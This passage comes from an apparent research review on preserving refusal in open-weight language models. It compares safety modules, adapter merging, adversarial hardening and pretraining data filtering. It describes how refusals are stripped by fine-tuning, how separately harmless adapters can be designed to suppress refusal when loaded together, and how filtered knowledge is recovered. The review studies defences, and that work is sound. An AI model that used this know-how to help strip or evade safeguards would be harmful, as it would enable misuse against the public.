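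The fingerprint is the average hidden state at each layer l, taken at the end of each prompt:

aₗ = (1/50) Σᵢ hₗ(xᵢ)

The hypernetwork receives the direction of this average and the logarithm of its length separately. An average of (3, 4), for example, has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and length 5. The hypernetwork generates a side network with 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the main model's. Each side layer takes a mixture of the previous side layer's output and the main model's hidden state, which is shrunk to fit.

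The fingerprint reflects the subject matter as well as the effects of fine-tuning, because the 50 prompts come from the copy's own field. *HyperRepair* (2026) generates similar side networks to recover lost general abilities. It separates subject matter from the effects of fine-tuning better, because it gives every model the same prompts and measures the change from the pretrained model.

Aliev and colleagues used 22 datasets and two instruction-tuned models. In each of three rounds, they trained the hypernetwork on model copies from 18 datasets and tested it on copies from the other four. The table gives averages over the 12 test copies, in percent. The side networks were trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, though not the ones in the test, and on none from AdvBench or HEx-PHI. OneShot, the repair by Zhang, He and colleagues, trains a model on a single refusal example.

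| Model | Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | OneShot | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| | Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Task accuracy | 47.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
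| | Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| | Task accuracy | 53.4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

These results on standard harmful prompts are excellent, and HyperSafe lowers task accuracy much less than OneShot does. But Aliev and colleagues did not run a dedicated over-refusal test such as XSTest, so task accuracy is the main evidence about wrongly refused prompts.

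That evidence still gives a minimum for the share of harmless prompts that HyperSafe refuses. HyperSafe doesn't change the answer to a prompt it lets through, so any lost accuracy must come from prompts it refused. On AG News, which involves sorting news articles by subject, the Llama copy's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, so HyperSafe must have refused at least 3.5% of these harmless prompts. The average loss across all the tasks was much smaller, but the tasks mostly used ordinary questions, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous would be harder for HyperSafe to recognize as harmless.

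Aliev and colleagues also compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier with 12 billion parameters. They report harmful rates for Llama Guard of 6.5% on AdvBench, 6.7% on HEx-PHI and 53.6% on BeaverTails. The last figure is probably the share of prompts that Llama Guard failed to flag, many of which the model would have refused or answered harmlessly. It can't be the share that got harmful answers, because the fine-tuned Llama copies averaged only 22.4% with no filter. The comparison therefore exaggerates HyperSafe's lead.

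The side network adds only 3% to 4% to the model's parameters, and generating it takes less than a minute on one GPU. After it scores a safe prompt, the side network stops running, so each token of the answer takes the same compute as before. The publisher does most of the work, because every base model needs its own set of altered copies and side networks.

It is unclear whether each copy needs its own side network. Aliev and colleagues took side networks generated for four copies fine-tuned with adapters and used them, unchanged, on copies fine-tuned on the same data with every weight trainable. Harmful answers stayed at or below 0.1%. This is good evidence that a side network still works after some change in the model. It also suggests that one shared network might work nearly as well, but the published comparisons don't include one.

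### Whether the modules would work on a stripped model

Neither module has a published test on a model whose refusals were deliberately removed, or with another party's adapter loaded at the same time. Aliev and colleagues came closer to the second case with HyperSafe by merging a task adapter into each model copy before generating its side network, but they made those adapters themselves from ordinary data. CLEAR's developers also tested a version of Alpaca-7B that had some safety training but refused weakly. Attack success on HarmBench fell from 22.5% to 0.5%, but the model still refused only 46% of unsafe XSTest prompts, and over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 9.2%. Because that model had never refused reliably, the test doesn't show whether CLEAR works after refusals have been removed.

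To work on a changed model, a module has to recognise harmful prompts and then produce a refusal. The best evidence on recognition comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted linear probes on eight original chat models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 copies fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of the copies, the rate of compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

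The probes' accuracy depended on which token's hidden state they used. At the last token of the user's request, they still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every copy, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. They did worse at the last of the formatting tokens that chat software adds between the request and the answer. In the copies with weakened refusal, the probe's original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that token, compared with at most 3% at the last token of the request.

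CLEAR's gate uses hidden states from the whole prompt. When Cao and colleagues averaged these states over the request's tokens, at least 90% of the original separation remained. A gate trained on the original model could therefore keep working after ordinary fine-tuning, at least on familiar kinds of prompts.

Unfamiliar prompts are a bigger problem. On harmful requests from new sources, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51%, even in the original models. The probe just before the answer flagged 97% to 99%, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The later probe seems to measure the model's tendency to refuse, which fine-tuning weakens.

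Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a similar trade-off on reworded prompts. They tested 15 instruction-tuned models and allowed each monitor as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced. A linear probe at the end of the request caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32.1%. A monitor placed just before the answer caught 43.9%, but its scores followed the model's own decision to refuse, so it would probably help little on a model that no longer refuses. CLEAR's gate may do better because it was trained on far more examples, many of them disguised prompts. However, a harmful prompt with a low q still gets almost no protection.

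A gate carried over from the original model could need a new cut-off on a stripped copy, as Lee and colleagues' probes mostly did. A gate fitted to the stripped copy might work better. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports an AUROC above 0.97 for probes fitted to the late layers of three code-writing models that complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests.

HyperSafe has an advantage because it sends flagged prompts straight to a refusal response, so the stripped model doesn't have to produce one. CLEAR's adapter would face the same carry-over problem as a fixed safety adapter. HyperSafe's weakness is that its hypernetwork has learned only from harmlessly fine-tuned copies. When Aliev and colleagues left the copies trained on general instructions out of the hypernetwork's training, harmful answers on the test copies rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. A deliberately stripped model probably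 differs even more from the copies the hypernetwork learned from.

### Who can leave the module out

Like any restoring module, a gated adapter or side network has no effect if whoever runs the model leaves it out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider external safeguards in general valuable to release alongside open weights, but trivial for someone with the model to disable. They also note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

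This argument is correct, and better detection wouldn't change that. CLEAR's developers tested their module, with an extra defence added, against attacks that alter a model's hidden states directly. On Gemma-2-2B-it, these attacks succeeded 0% to 18.4% of the time, compared with 31% to 54% for an always-on adapter. But anyone able to alter the hidden states could also leave the module out, so only safeguards built into the weights might hinder them.

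The argument applies to the person who runs the model, though, who often isn't the person writing the prompts. Even a hostile customer of a hosted service can't unload the service's module. Hosts already use other external safeguards this way. Microsoft, for example, turns on content filters by default for catalogue models offered through its serverless service.

The main reply to the argument is that careless deployment may cause much of the harm. Refusal can disappear by accident, as it did in the 84 copies that Cao and colleagues made with harmless data, one of which complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. An operator who tested the model only on its intended task would not notice, and a safety module switched on by default would help even if the operator didn't know about the problem.

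Evidence also suggests that many people run models without much protection. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. According to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, the scan found about 175,000 of these computers in 130 countries, without the guardrails and monitoring that commercial providers normally use. Roughly half could run code or interact with other systems. People other than the operator can send prompts to these models, so a default module could block some misuse.

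But an exposed computer is not proof of harm, and the scan doesn't show how many operators were careless or how many of the models had lost their refusals. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the harm from open-weight models comes from careless operators and how much from hostile ones. The reply is a good reason to ship a module by default, but it doesn't show that this would prevent most of the harm.

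A default also helps only if operators leave it on, and they are less likely to do so if it makes ordinary answers worse. Even a well-meaning operator has a reason to remove an always-on adapter that lowers a model's maths score by more than eight points. CLEAR's gate reduces that loss on Llama, but it doubles over-refusal on Gemma, which could also give operators a reason to remove it.

The default also has to suit the altered copy. HyperSafe is designed for this, but someone has to compute the fingerprint after each round of fine-tuning, and a careless operator is unlikely to do so. A host or a maker of fine-tuning software could automate that step, since it takes about a minute and needs no harmful examples.

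## Loading several modules at once

Operators who load a safety module often load others with it, such as one for medical vocabulary and one for the company's house style. In most of the ordinary combinations that researchers have tested, a model that refused harmful requests with each module loaded alone also refused them with all the modules loaded. However, the way modules work does not guarantee this.

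### How two small losses can add up

Take again an invented model that refuses when its refusal score is above zero, and call that score its margin. Each of two modules lowers the margin by 0.6:

| Modules loaded | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Refuses |
| First only | 0.4 | Refuses |
| Second only | 0.4 | Refuses |
| Both | −0.2 | Complies |

A test that records only whether the model refused would give the same result in the first three rows and would not show that each module had used up more than half of the margin.

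Testing every pair of modules can still miss a failure that appears only when three are loaded together. If the margin starts at 1 and each of three modules lowers it by 0.4, any two leave it at 0.2 and the model still refuses, but all three bring it to −0.2 and the model stops refusing.

### Why the effects need not add

When two adapters modify the same weight matrix W, their changes add, giving W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. But changes in earlier layers also alter the input to later layers, as with a safety adapter on an altered model.

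Imagine a network with just two layers, each of which multiplies its input by 1, so that an input of 1 gives a margin of 1. One module cuts the first multiplier to 0.4 and another cuts the second to 0.4. Either module alone gives a margin of 0.4, as before, but both together give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the model still refuses:

(1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.6) = 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.36

The final 0.36 is an interaction that exists only when both modules are loaded. It raises the margin here, but an interaction can also lower it. If the first module raised its multiplier to 1.5 and the second cut its own to 0.2, adding their separate effects would give a predicted margin of 0.7, while the real margin would be 0.3. A real model has dozens of layers and many steps that are not simple multiplication, so there is no general rule for the size or sign of these interactions.

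The strength of each module matters as well. The usual recipe for merging two modules is

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

where θ_base is the base model's weights, τ₁ and τ₂ are the changes the modules make, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strengths. Many people set both strengths to ½, which averages the two modified models. If effects on refusal simply added, the merged model's refusal rate would then be the average of the two separate rates.

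*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, one trained to refuse jailbreak prompts and the other to grade how harmful a medical prompt is. The first copy refused 88.0% of jailbreak prompts and the second refused 0.8%. Averaging the two copies' weights produced a model that refused 81.1%, far above the 44.4% average of their refusal rates. But its grading accuracy was only 12.7%, compared with 77.0% for the grading copy. Three other merging methods also kept most of the refusals and lost the grading ability.

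The two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so modules can interfere badly even when their updates don't point in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues think the interference came mainly from a difference in size, because the refusal copy's changes were four to five times as large as the other copy's in each layer. When they retrained the refusal copy on much less data, which shrank its largest changes, three of the four methods still failed to preserve the grading. The fourth kept a little more of it but refused only 29.2% of jailbreak prompts.

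A merge can also lose refusals that a safety module supplied. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for every combination of five specialised versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The safety version refused 89.1% of HarmBench prompts, the version strongest at maths refused 34.4%, and the version strongest at following instructions refused 33.8%. If the effects added, merging either of the last two with the safety version at equal strength should give nearly the same refusal rate, about 62% if each counts for half. The merge with the instruction-following version refused 62.5%, but the merge with the maths version refused only 36.9%. On a second set of harmful prompts, the instruction-following merge refused 70.6% and the maths merge 47.4%.

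This is good evidence that a module's refusal rate when loaded alone does not predict how it will affect another module. Only one of the five versions refused reliably to begin with, so this does not show safe modules becoming unsafe together. With all five merged, the refusal rate was 35.6%, probably in part because the safety changes made up a smaller share of the total.

Loading several modules together doesn't reliably combine their useful skills either. In *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found that averaging adapters, or choosing between them for each input, often failed to combine knowledge from unrelated training sets.

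### Ordinary merges that kept refusal

The most direct evidence for the assumption comes from a control experiment by Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*. They took six chat models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned each on five ordinary datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school maths. They then merged the five resulting versions in every possible pair, which gave ten merged models for each original. The average attack success rates on plain harmful requests from AdvBench were:

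| Original model | Average over ten merged pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1% |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 3% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat | 4% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 4% |

These averages could hide one bad pair. An average of 4% over ten pairs could mean a rate of 40% for one pair and zero for the other nine. Even in that worst case, no merged model would have answered most of the harmful requests, and the averages for the two Llama-2 models nearly rule out a bad pair.

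Wang and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B are similarly reassuring. All 26 merges of two or more specialised versions refused 81% to 90% of HarmBench prompts. Merges without the safety version still refused 81% to 86%, so most of the refusal probably came from the starting model. In the Llama-3.2-3B experiment, by contrast, the versions without safety training refused only 22% to 34% on their own.

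Modules may be easier to merge when the base model already behaves well. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared merging methods on five kinds of task, including safety. With the standard recipe, merges built on the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B kept 72.9% of the specialised models' performance, compared with 93.9% for merges built on its instruction-tuned version. These figures are averages over all five kinds of task, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal.

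However, an ordinary module can weaken refusals in some instruction-tuned models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a harmless maths adapter into three such models at five strengths and tested them on 400 HarmBench prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B started with attack success rates of 20% and 17%, and the adapter did not raise either rate at any strength. The apparent drop in both rates was largely due to an error in judging answers to copyright-related prompts. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 48% to between 51% and 65%, about as much as with a module made to remove refusals.

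Ma and colleagues added one module at a time, so they didn't test combinations directly. But their results suggest that a base model with weak refusal can lose less of it before becoming unsafe. They also found that a good score on fixed prompts can be misleading. When they used an automated search for prompts that get around refusal, the Qwen models with the maths adapter gave harmful answers 28% to 38% of the time, while the Llama models did so at most 12% of the time. Qwen without the adapter reached 48%, so merging in the adapter had not caused the weakness.

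Another kind of merge blends an instruction-tuned model with its own pretrained version. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this to make models less overconfident. They checked for harm with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and ToxiGen, which deals with toxic language. WMDP scores hardly moved across the whole range of blends, including the two unblended versions, with Gemma-3-12B scoring 56.2 to 58.8 and Qwen2.5-7B scoring 58.4 to 62.5.

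ToxiGen scores, where higher is safer, changed much more. Gemma's fell from 86.4 to 58.2 when the blend contained 10% of the pretrained model, which scored 43.2 on its own, so a tenth of the change in the weights accounted for about two thirds of the fall in the score. Qwen's fell from 82.8 to 58.1 with a 10% blend.

Hu and colleagues argue that a blend is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Qwen's blends fell slightly short of this on ToxiGen, scoring 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3 for the pretrained model. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures refusal, and the stable WMDP scores are weak evidence of safety because a model can lose all its refusals and keep the same knowledge.

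### Accidental and deliberate combinations

Nobody chose the modules in any of these merges to weaken refusal together, so any loss of refusal was accidental. Tests on a sample of merges give a fair idea of how often such accidental losses happen with similar modules and base models. The results so far suggest that they are uncommon when the base model refuses strongly.

Ding (2026) showed in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters that look harmless individually can suppress refusal when deliberately loaded together.

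Someone can deliberately design a set of modules that each pass a safety test alone but are harmful when loaded together. Passing results for the individual modules therefore don't rule out a harmful set, and a low rate of accidental harm is little evidence about the risk of deliberate harm. The operator who loads the set may be honest and know only that each module came with a good safety score.

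Random testing is also much less likely to find a set of modules designed to remove refusals than to find one that removes them by accident. A collection of 100 modules has 4,950 possible pairs. Suppose 2% of those pairs remove the model's refusals by accident. A tester who tries 100 random pairs has about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the only bad pair is one that somebody designed, the same 100 tests have about a 2% chance of including it.

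### An audit of public adapters

People who combine public adapters face a more basic problem, which is that many of the files don't suit the model they want to use. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, searched the Hugging Face Hub for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They drew a random sample of 40 search results for each model and made two checks:

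1. The base model named in the adapter's settings file had to match the intended model exactly, including the version.
2. The overall size of the adapter's changes to the weights had to exceed a small threshold, so that the adapter did something.

Only 6 of the 80 adapters passed, all of them for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had almost empty updates. The other 74 adapters were not necessarily faulty, since an adapter for version 0.2 of Mistral may work well on that version. The result shows how often someone choosing from search results would get an adapter unsuitable for their intended model.

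Aharon and colleagues then merged four suitable adapters (for maths, code, general language and medicine) into Llama at full strength, and tried adding two that had failed the audit. The table shows the share of GSM8K maths problems and HumanEval programming problems that the model solved.

| Adapters merged into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four suitable adapters | 61.5% | 47.6% |
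| The same four and a nearly empty one | 61.2% | 47.6% |
| The same four and one made for Llama 3 | 38.1% | 40.9% |

The nearly empty adapter made almost no difference, as expected. An empty safety module would be more of a problem, because an operator who trusted its description would believe the model had protection it lacked.

The adapter made for Llama 3 lowered the GSM8K score by another 23 points. Its Hub page listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its settings file named Llama 3. Aharon and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch, but they report no test of the adapter on Llama 3. The adapter's changes were also nearly three times as large as those of the largest suitable adapter, so it might have damaged any model. A quick check on ten short prompts did not reveal the problem because the adapter changed the model's next-token predictions about as much as ordinary adapters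 did.

Even the suitable adapters caused large losses at full strength. In the main set of runs, loading the four together cut GSM8K accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% and HumanEval accuracy from 62.8% to 44.5%. Halving every adapter's strength raised these scores to 70.5% and 56.1%. Half strength is a sensible setting for preserving skills, but it would also halve the strength of any safety adapter in the set.

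The GSM8K results also show that adding up adapters' separate effects is an unreliable way to predict their combined effect. On Llama, the four adapters' separate effects sum to a loss of about 10.6 points, close to the 9.2 to 10.5 points that the merge lost in different runs. On Mistral, one adapter alone gained 2.9 points and another lost 13.3, which sums to a loss of 10.4, but the two together lost only 5.1, about half as much.

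Aharon and colleagues measured capability, not refusal. An adapter that removes refusals would pass their two checks if it named the right base model and made large enough changes, and they note that harmful adapters are a separate problem. The audit is still a useful first step, because an operator learns little about the right version of a model from a refusal test on the wrong one. It also requires few resources, whereas poor documentation makes other checks difficult. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* that limited documentation makes it hard to choose which public adapters to merge.

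### How many combinations there are to test

A collection of n modules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 100 modules, that is 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If one refusal test takes ten minutes on one GPU, testing all the pairs would take 34 days, and testing the triples as well would bring the total to more than three years. A 101st module would add 100 pairs and 4,950 triples.

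These figures assume one base model and one strength for each module. If operators could set each module to one of five strengths, every pair would have 25 versions, and the 4,950 pairs would yield 123,750 different models.

The average refusal rate would not be a safe substitute for testing each pair. In Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B experiment, the average over all ten pairs was 38.0%, but individual pairs ranged from 28.8% to 62.5%. Testing only pairs would not be enough either. Adding any one of the other three versions to the best pair lowered its refusal rate from 62.5% to between 47% and 48%, with all the versions in each merge at equal strength.

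The table compares three policies for a collection of 100 modules, from which an operator may load up to three at a time.

| Policy | Combinations to test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Test every pair and triple | 166,650 | Too slow, and out of date whenever someone adds a module |
| Test only the set to be deployed | 1 | Needs repeating after every change to the set |
| Allow only one task module with one fixed safety module | 100 | Rules out many useful combinations |

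Testing every combination of modules is realistic only for small collections, not for a public site with thousands of adapters. A company with ten approved modules has 45 pairs and 120 triples, which it could test in a little over a day at ten minutes each.

For most operators, the second policy is clearly the best. It tests the model that people will use, so it needs no assumption about how the modules' effects combine, and it can catch harmful combinations, whether deliberate or accidental. The operator has to load the modules exactly as in deployment, with the same base model, strengths and number format, and repeat the test after changing any of them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) recommends testing merged models with adversarial tests as well as standard benchmarks. Ma and colleagues' results for Qwen support this, because testing with fixed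 prompts alone had made its merges look much safer than they were.

Restricting combinations makes more sense for a company that runs a model for many customers and lets each customer choose modules. The company can't run a long test every time a customer changes the selection, but it can test a short list of permitted sets in advance and have its software reject the rest. A site that only distributes modules can't enforce such a list, because people load the files on their own machines. It can still publish the exact sets it has tested, so that operators don't treat one module's good score as evidence about a whole set.

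## Hardening a model before its weights are released

Testing a set of modules helps an operator who wants the model to refuse, but only safeguards built into the weights before release might hinder someone who wants it to comply. Hardening means building in such safeguards. Some hardening methods train the model to keep refusing after harmful changes. Data filtering instead keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that its answers would contain little dangerous information if it stopped refusing.

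### Training against a network that writes harmful adapters

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, train a model to keep refusing with harmful adapters in place. Ideally, the developer would find weights θ that solve this problem:

minimise over θ [ maximise over A: L_harm(A(θ)) ], subject to L_cap(θ) ≤ ε

- A is any change an attacker could make, and A(θ) is the model after that change.
- L_harm is high when the changed model prefers harmful answers to safe ones.
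- L_cap is the unchanged model's loss on ordinary tasks, and ε is the most the developer will tolerate.

Hardening a model against fine-tuning can be written as a two-level optimisation. The inner problem is to find the attacker's best change to the model, and the outer problem is to find the weights that limit the damage. Every step of the outer problem depends on the answer to the inner one, so an exact solution would require running a complete fine-tuning attack for each small update to the model, which would take far too much compute.

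AntiDote replaces that attack with a hypernetwork, the kind of network that HyperSafe uses to generate its side networks. The hypernetwork takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs the two small matrices of an adapter in one quick pass. It can learn directly from how much damage its adapters do.

The model and the hypernetwork train on the same harmful prompts, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. With the generated adapter in place, the model's loss is

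L_safe = −log σ(log P(safe answer) − log P(harmful answer))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the safe answer's log-probability is 2 higher than the harmful answer's, the loss is about 0.13. If an adapter changes that lead of 2 into a deficit of 1, the loss rises to 1.31. The hypernetwork learns to raise this loss and the model learns to lower it. They take turns, so the model always faces an attacker that has adapted to its latest defences.

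A model trained only this way might become safe and useless. Sanyal and colleagues therefore remove the harmful adapter for a separate calculation and train the clean model on general instructions, creative tasks and maths. The full loss is

L = L_safe + 0.8 L_CE + 0.3 L_KL

L_CE is the usual next-token loss on good answers, and L_KL grows as the model's predictions drift from those of the original model. Removing the harmful adapter for this part gives the model a stable training target. Otherwise, the hypernetwork would keep disturbing the model while it learned maths.

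The hardening is also an adapter, of rank 16. A developer would have to merge it into the model's weights before release, because users could leave out a separate file. The developer would also have to keep the unhardened version private. All ten models that Sanyal and colleagues hardened are already public, so anyone who doesn't want the hardening can download the original.

### How well the hardened models kept refusing

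In the main test, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on data that was 20% harmful and 80% ordinary. They then measured how often it gave unsafe answers and how accurately it did the ordinary tasks. The table compares AntiDote with a baseline that had only standard supervised fine-tuning, and with Booster, an earlier hardening method. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe answers, baseline | Unsafe answers, Booster | Unsafe answers, AntiDote | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, AntiDote |
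|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 41.5 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Average of all ten models | 38.6 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 91.6 | 92.7 |

AntiDote produces far fewer unsafe answers than the baseline on every model, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its lead over Booster is much smaller. Sanyal and colleagues write that AntiDote consistently has the lowest rate of unsafe answers, but Booster did slightly better on Aya. Booster also did better in one of four further tests that used standard benchmarks as fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems, 6.5% of Booster's answers were unsafe, compared with 8.8% of AntiDote's.

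The defence might well perform worse under other conditions. BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts and answers, supplied part of the safety training data and part of the test, and its developers also made the classifier that judged the answers. The main comparison uses only one mix of data and doesn't include an attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it. As with layer freezing, a defence that withstands one amount of harmful data may fail against a larger amount.

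The hypernetwork is also an imperfect stand-in for a real attacker. It is stronger in one respect, because it can tailor an adapter to each prompt, while a downloaded adapter is the same for every prompt. But a real attacker trains an adapter for many steps on the hardened model itself, which may expose weaknesses that the hypernetwork never learned to exploit.

Defences against harmful fine-tuning have often proved weaker in outside tests than their developers reported. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas attacks by other researchers have usually succeeded within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Papers also differ in the attacks and measures they use, so researchers built *TamperBench* (2026), a common benchmark for hardened models. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible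 to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that defences designed to resist fine-tuning also failed against simpler interventions.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

AntiDote leaves the model's knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep a model from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

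Their filter has up to two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the dangerous subject.

The second stage keeps harmless documents that contain flagged words. Few documents reach this stage, so the whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

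O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained the baseline on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, they used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. For the "weak filter" model, they used the same blocklist in that phase, but applied both filtering stages in a shorter final phase with more scientific text.

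The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous subject. Multiple-choice scores can hide this, because a model can get 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored near chance on it.

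The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the strong filter removed many harmless documents and benchmarks cover only some of what a model can do. The models were also weaker than others of their size, so filtering could affect a leading model's abilities differently.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of those defences, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

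But 300 million tokens is only about one for every 1,800 used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the amount of training is modest, but expect the text to be harder to obtain. They note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless.

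Later tests also recovered the knowledge in far fewer steps. In Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the strong-filter model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps with one fine-tuning setting, but had not after 510 steps with another. An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B needed about 10 steps with the faster setting. These results don't flatly contradict the earlier one, because the strong-filter model started at 41% on a test that rewards guessing, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed the guessable questions. They do mean that the 10,000-step figure depends on the training and the test.

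### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested filtered models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The models did well when the summary was included.

Circuit breaking, applied after pretraining, trains a model to scramble its internal activations on text about the dangerous subject, so that it can't use such text in a prompt. Models pretrained on filtered data and then trained with circuit breaking failed questions on the subject even with a summary in the prompt. However, no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

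How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who already has a document containing the answer gains little from a model that repeats it. A model that can search for many documents and combine them could be more useful. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still help. Casper and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

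### Refusing and not knowing

A model can decline a question it could answer, or try to answer one it knows nothing about. Refusal and knowledge can therefore come in any combination:

| | Has the knowledge | Lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | An AntiDote model. It declines, but the answer is probably still in the weights. | A filtered model with refusal training. It declines and has little to reveal. |
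| Complies | A stripped model. It gives a useful answer. | A filtered model without refusal training. It tries to answer and usually gets it wrong. |

The Deep Ignorance models belong in the bottom right because O'Brien and colleagues gave them no instruction tuning. Rathi and Radford (2026) give a harmless example of how such a model answers in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered medicine out of the training text as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, then asked the models common health questions. One model answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

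The two kinds of safeguard need different tests. A scorer that counts any willing answer as harmful would rate the bone-cyst model as unsafe, even though its answer is useless. A knowledge test would show no benefit from AntiDote, which isn't meant to remove knowledge.

Filtering training data seems to keep harmful knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't seem to make refusals more durable. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas willingness to help with something harmful requires no particular fact and can be picked up almost anywhere.

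Even for knowledge, how well filtering works depends on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They add that model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed, which makes such results hard to compare.

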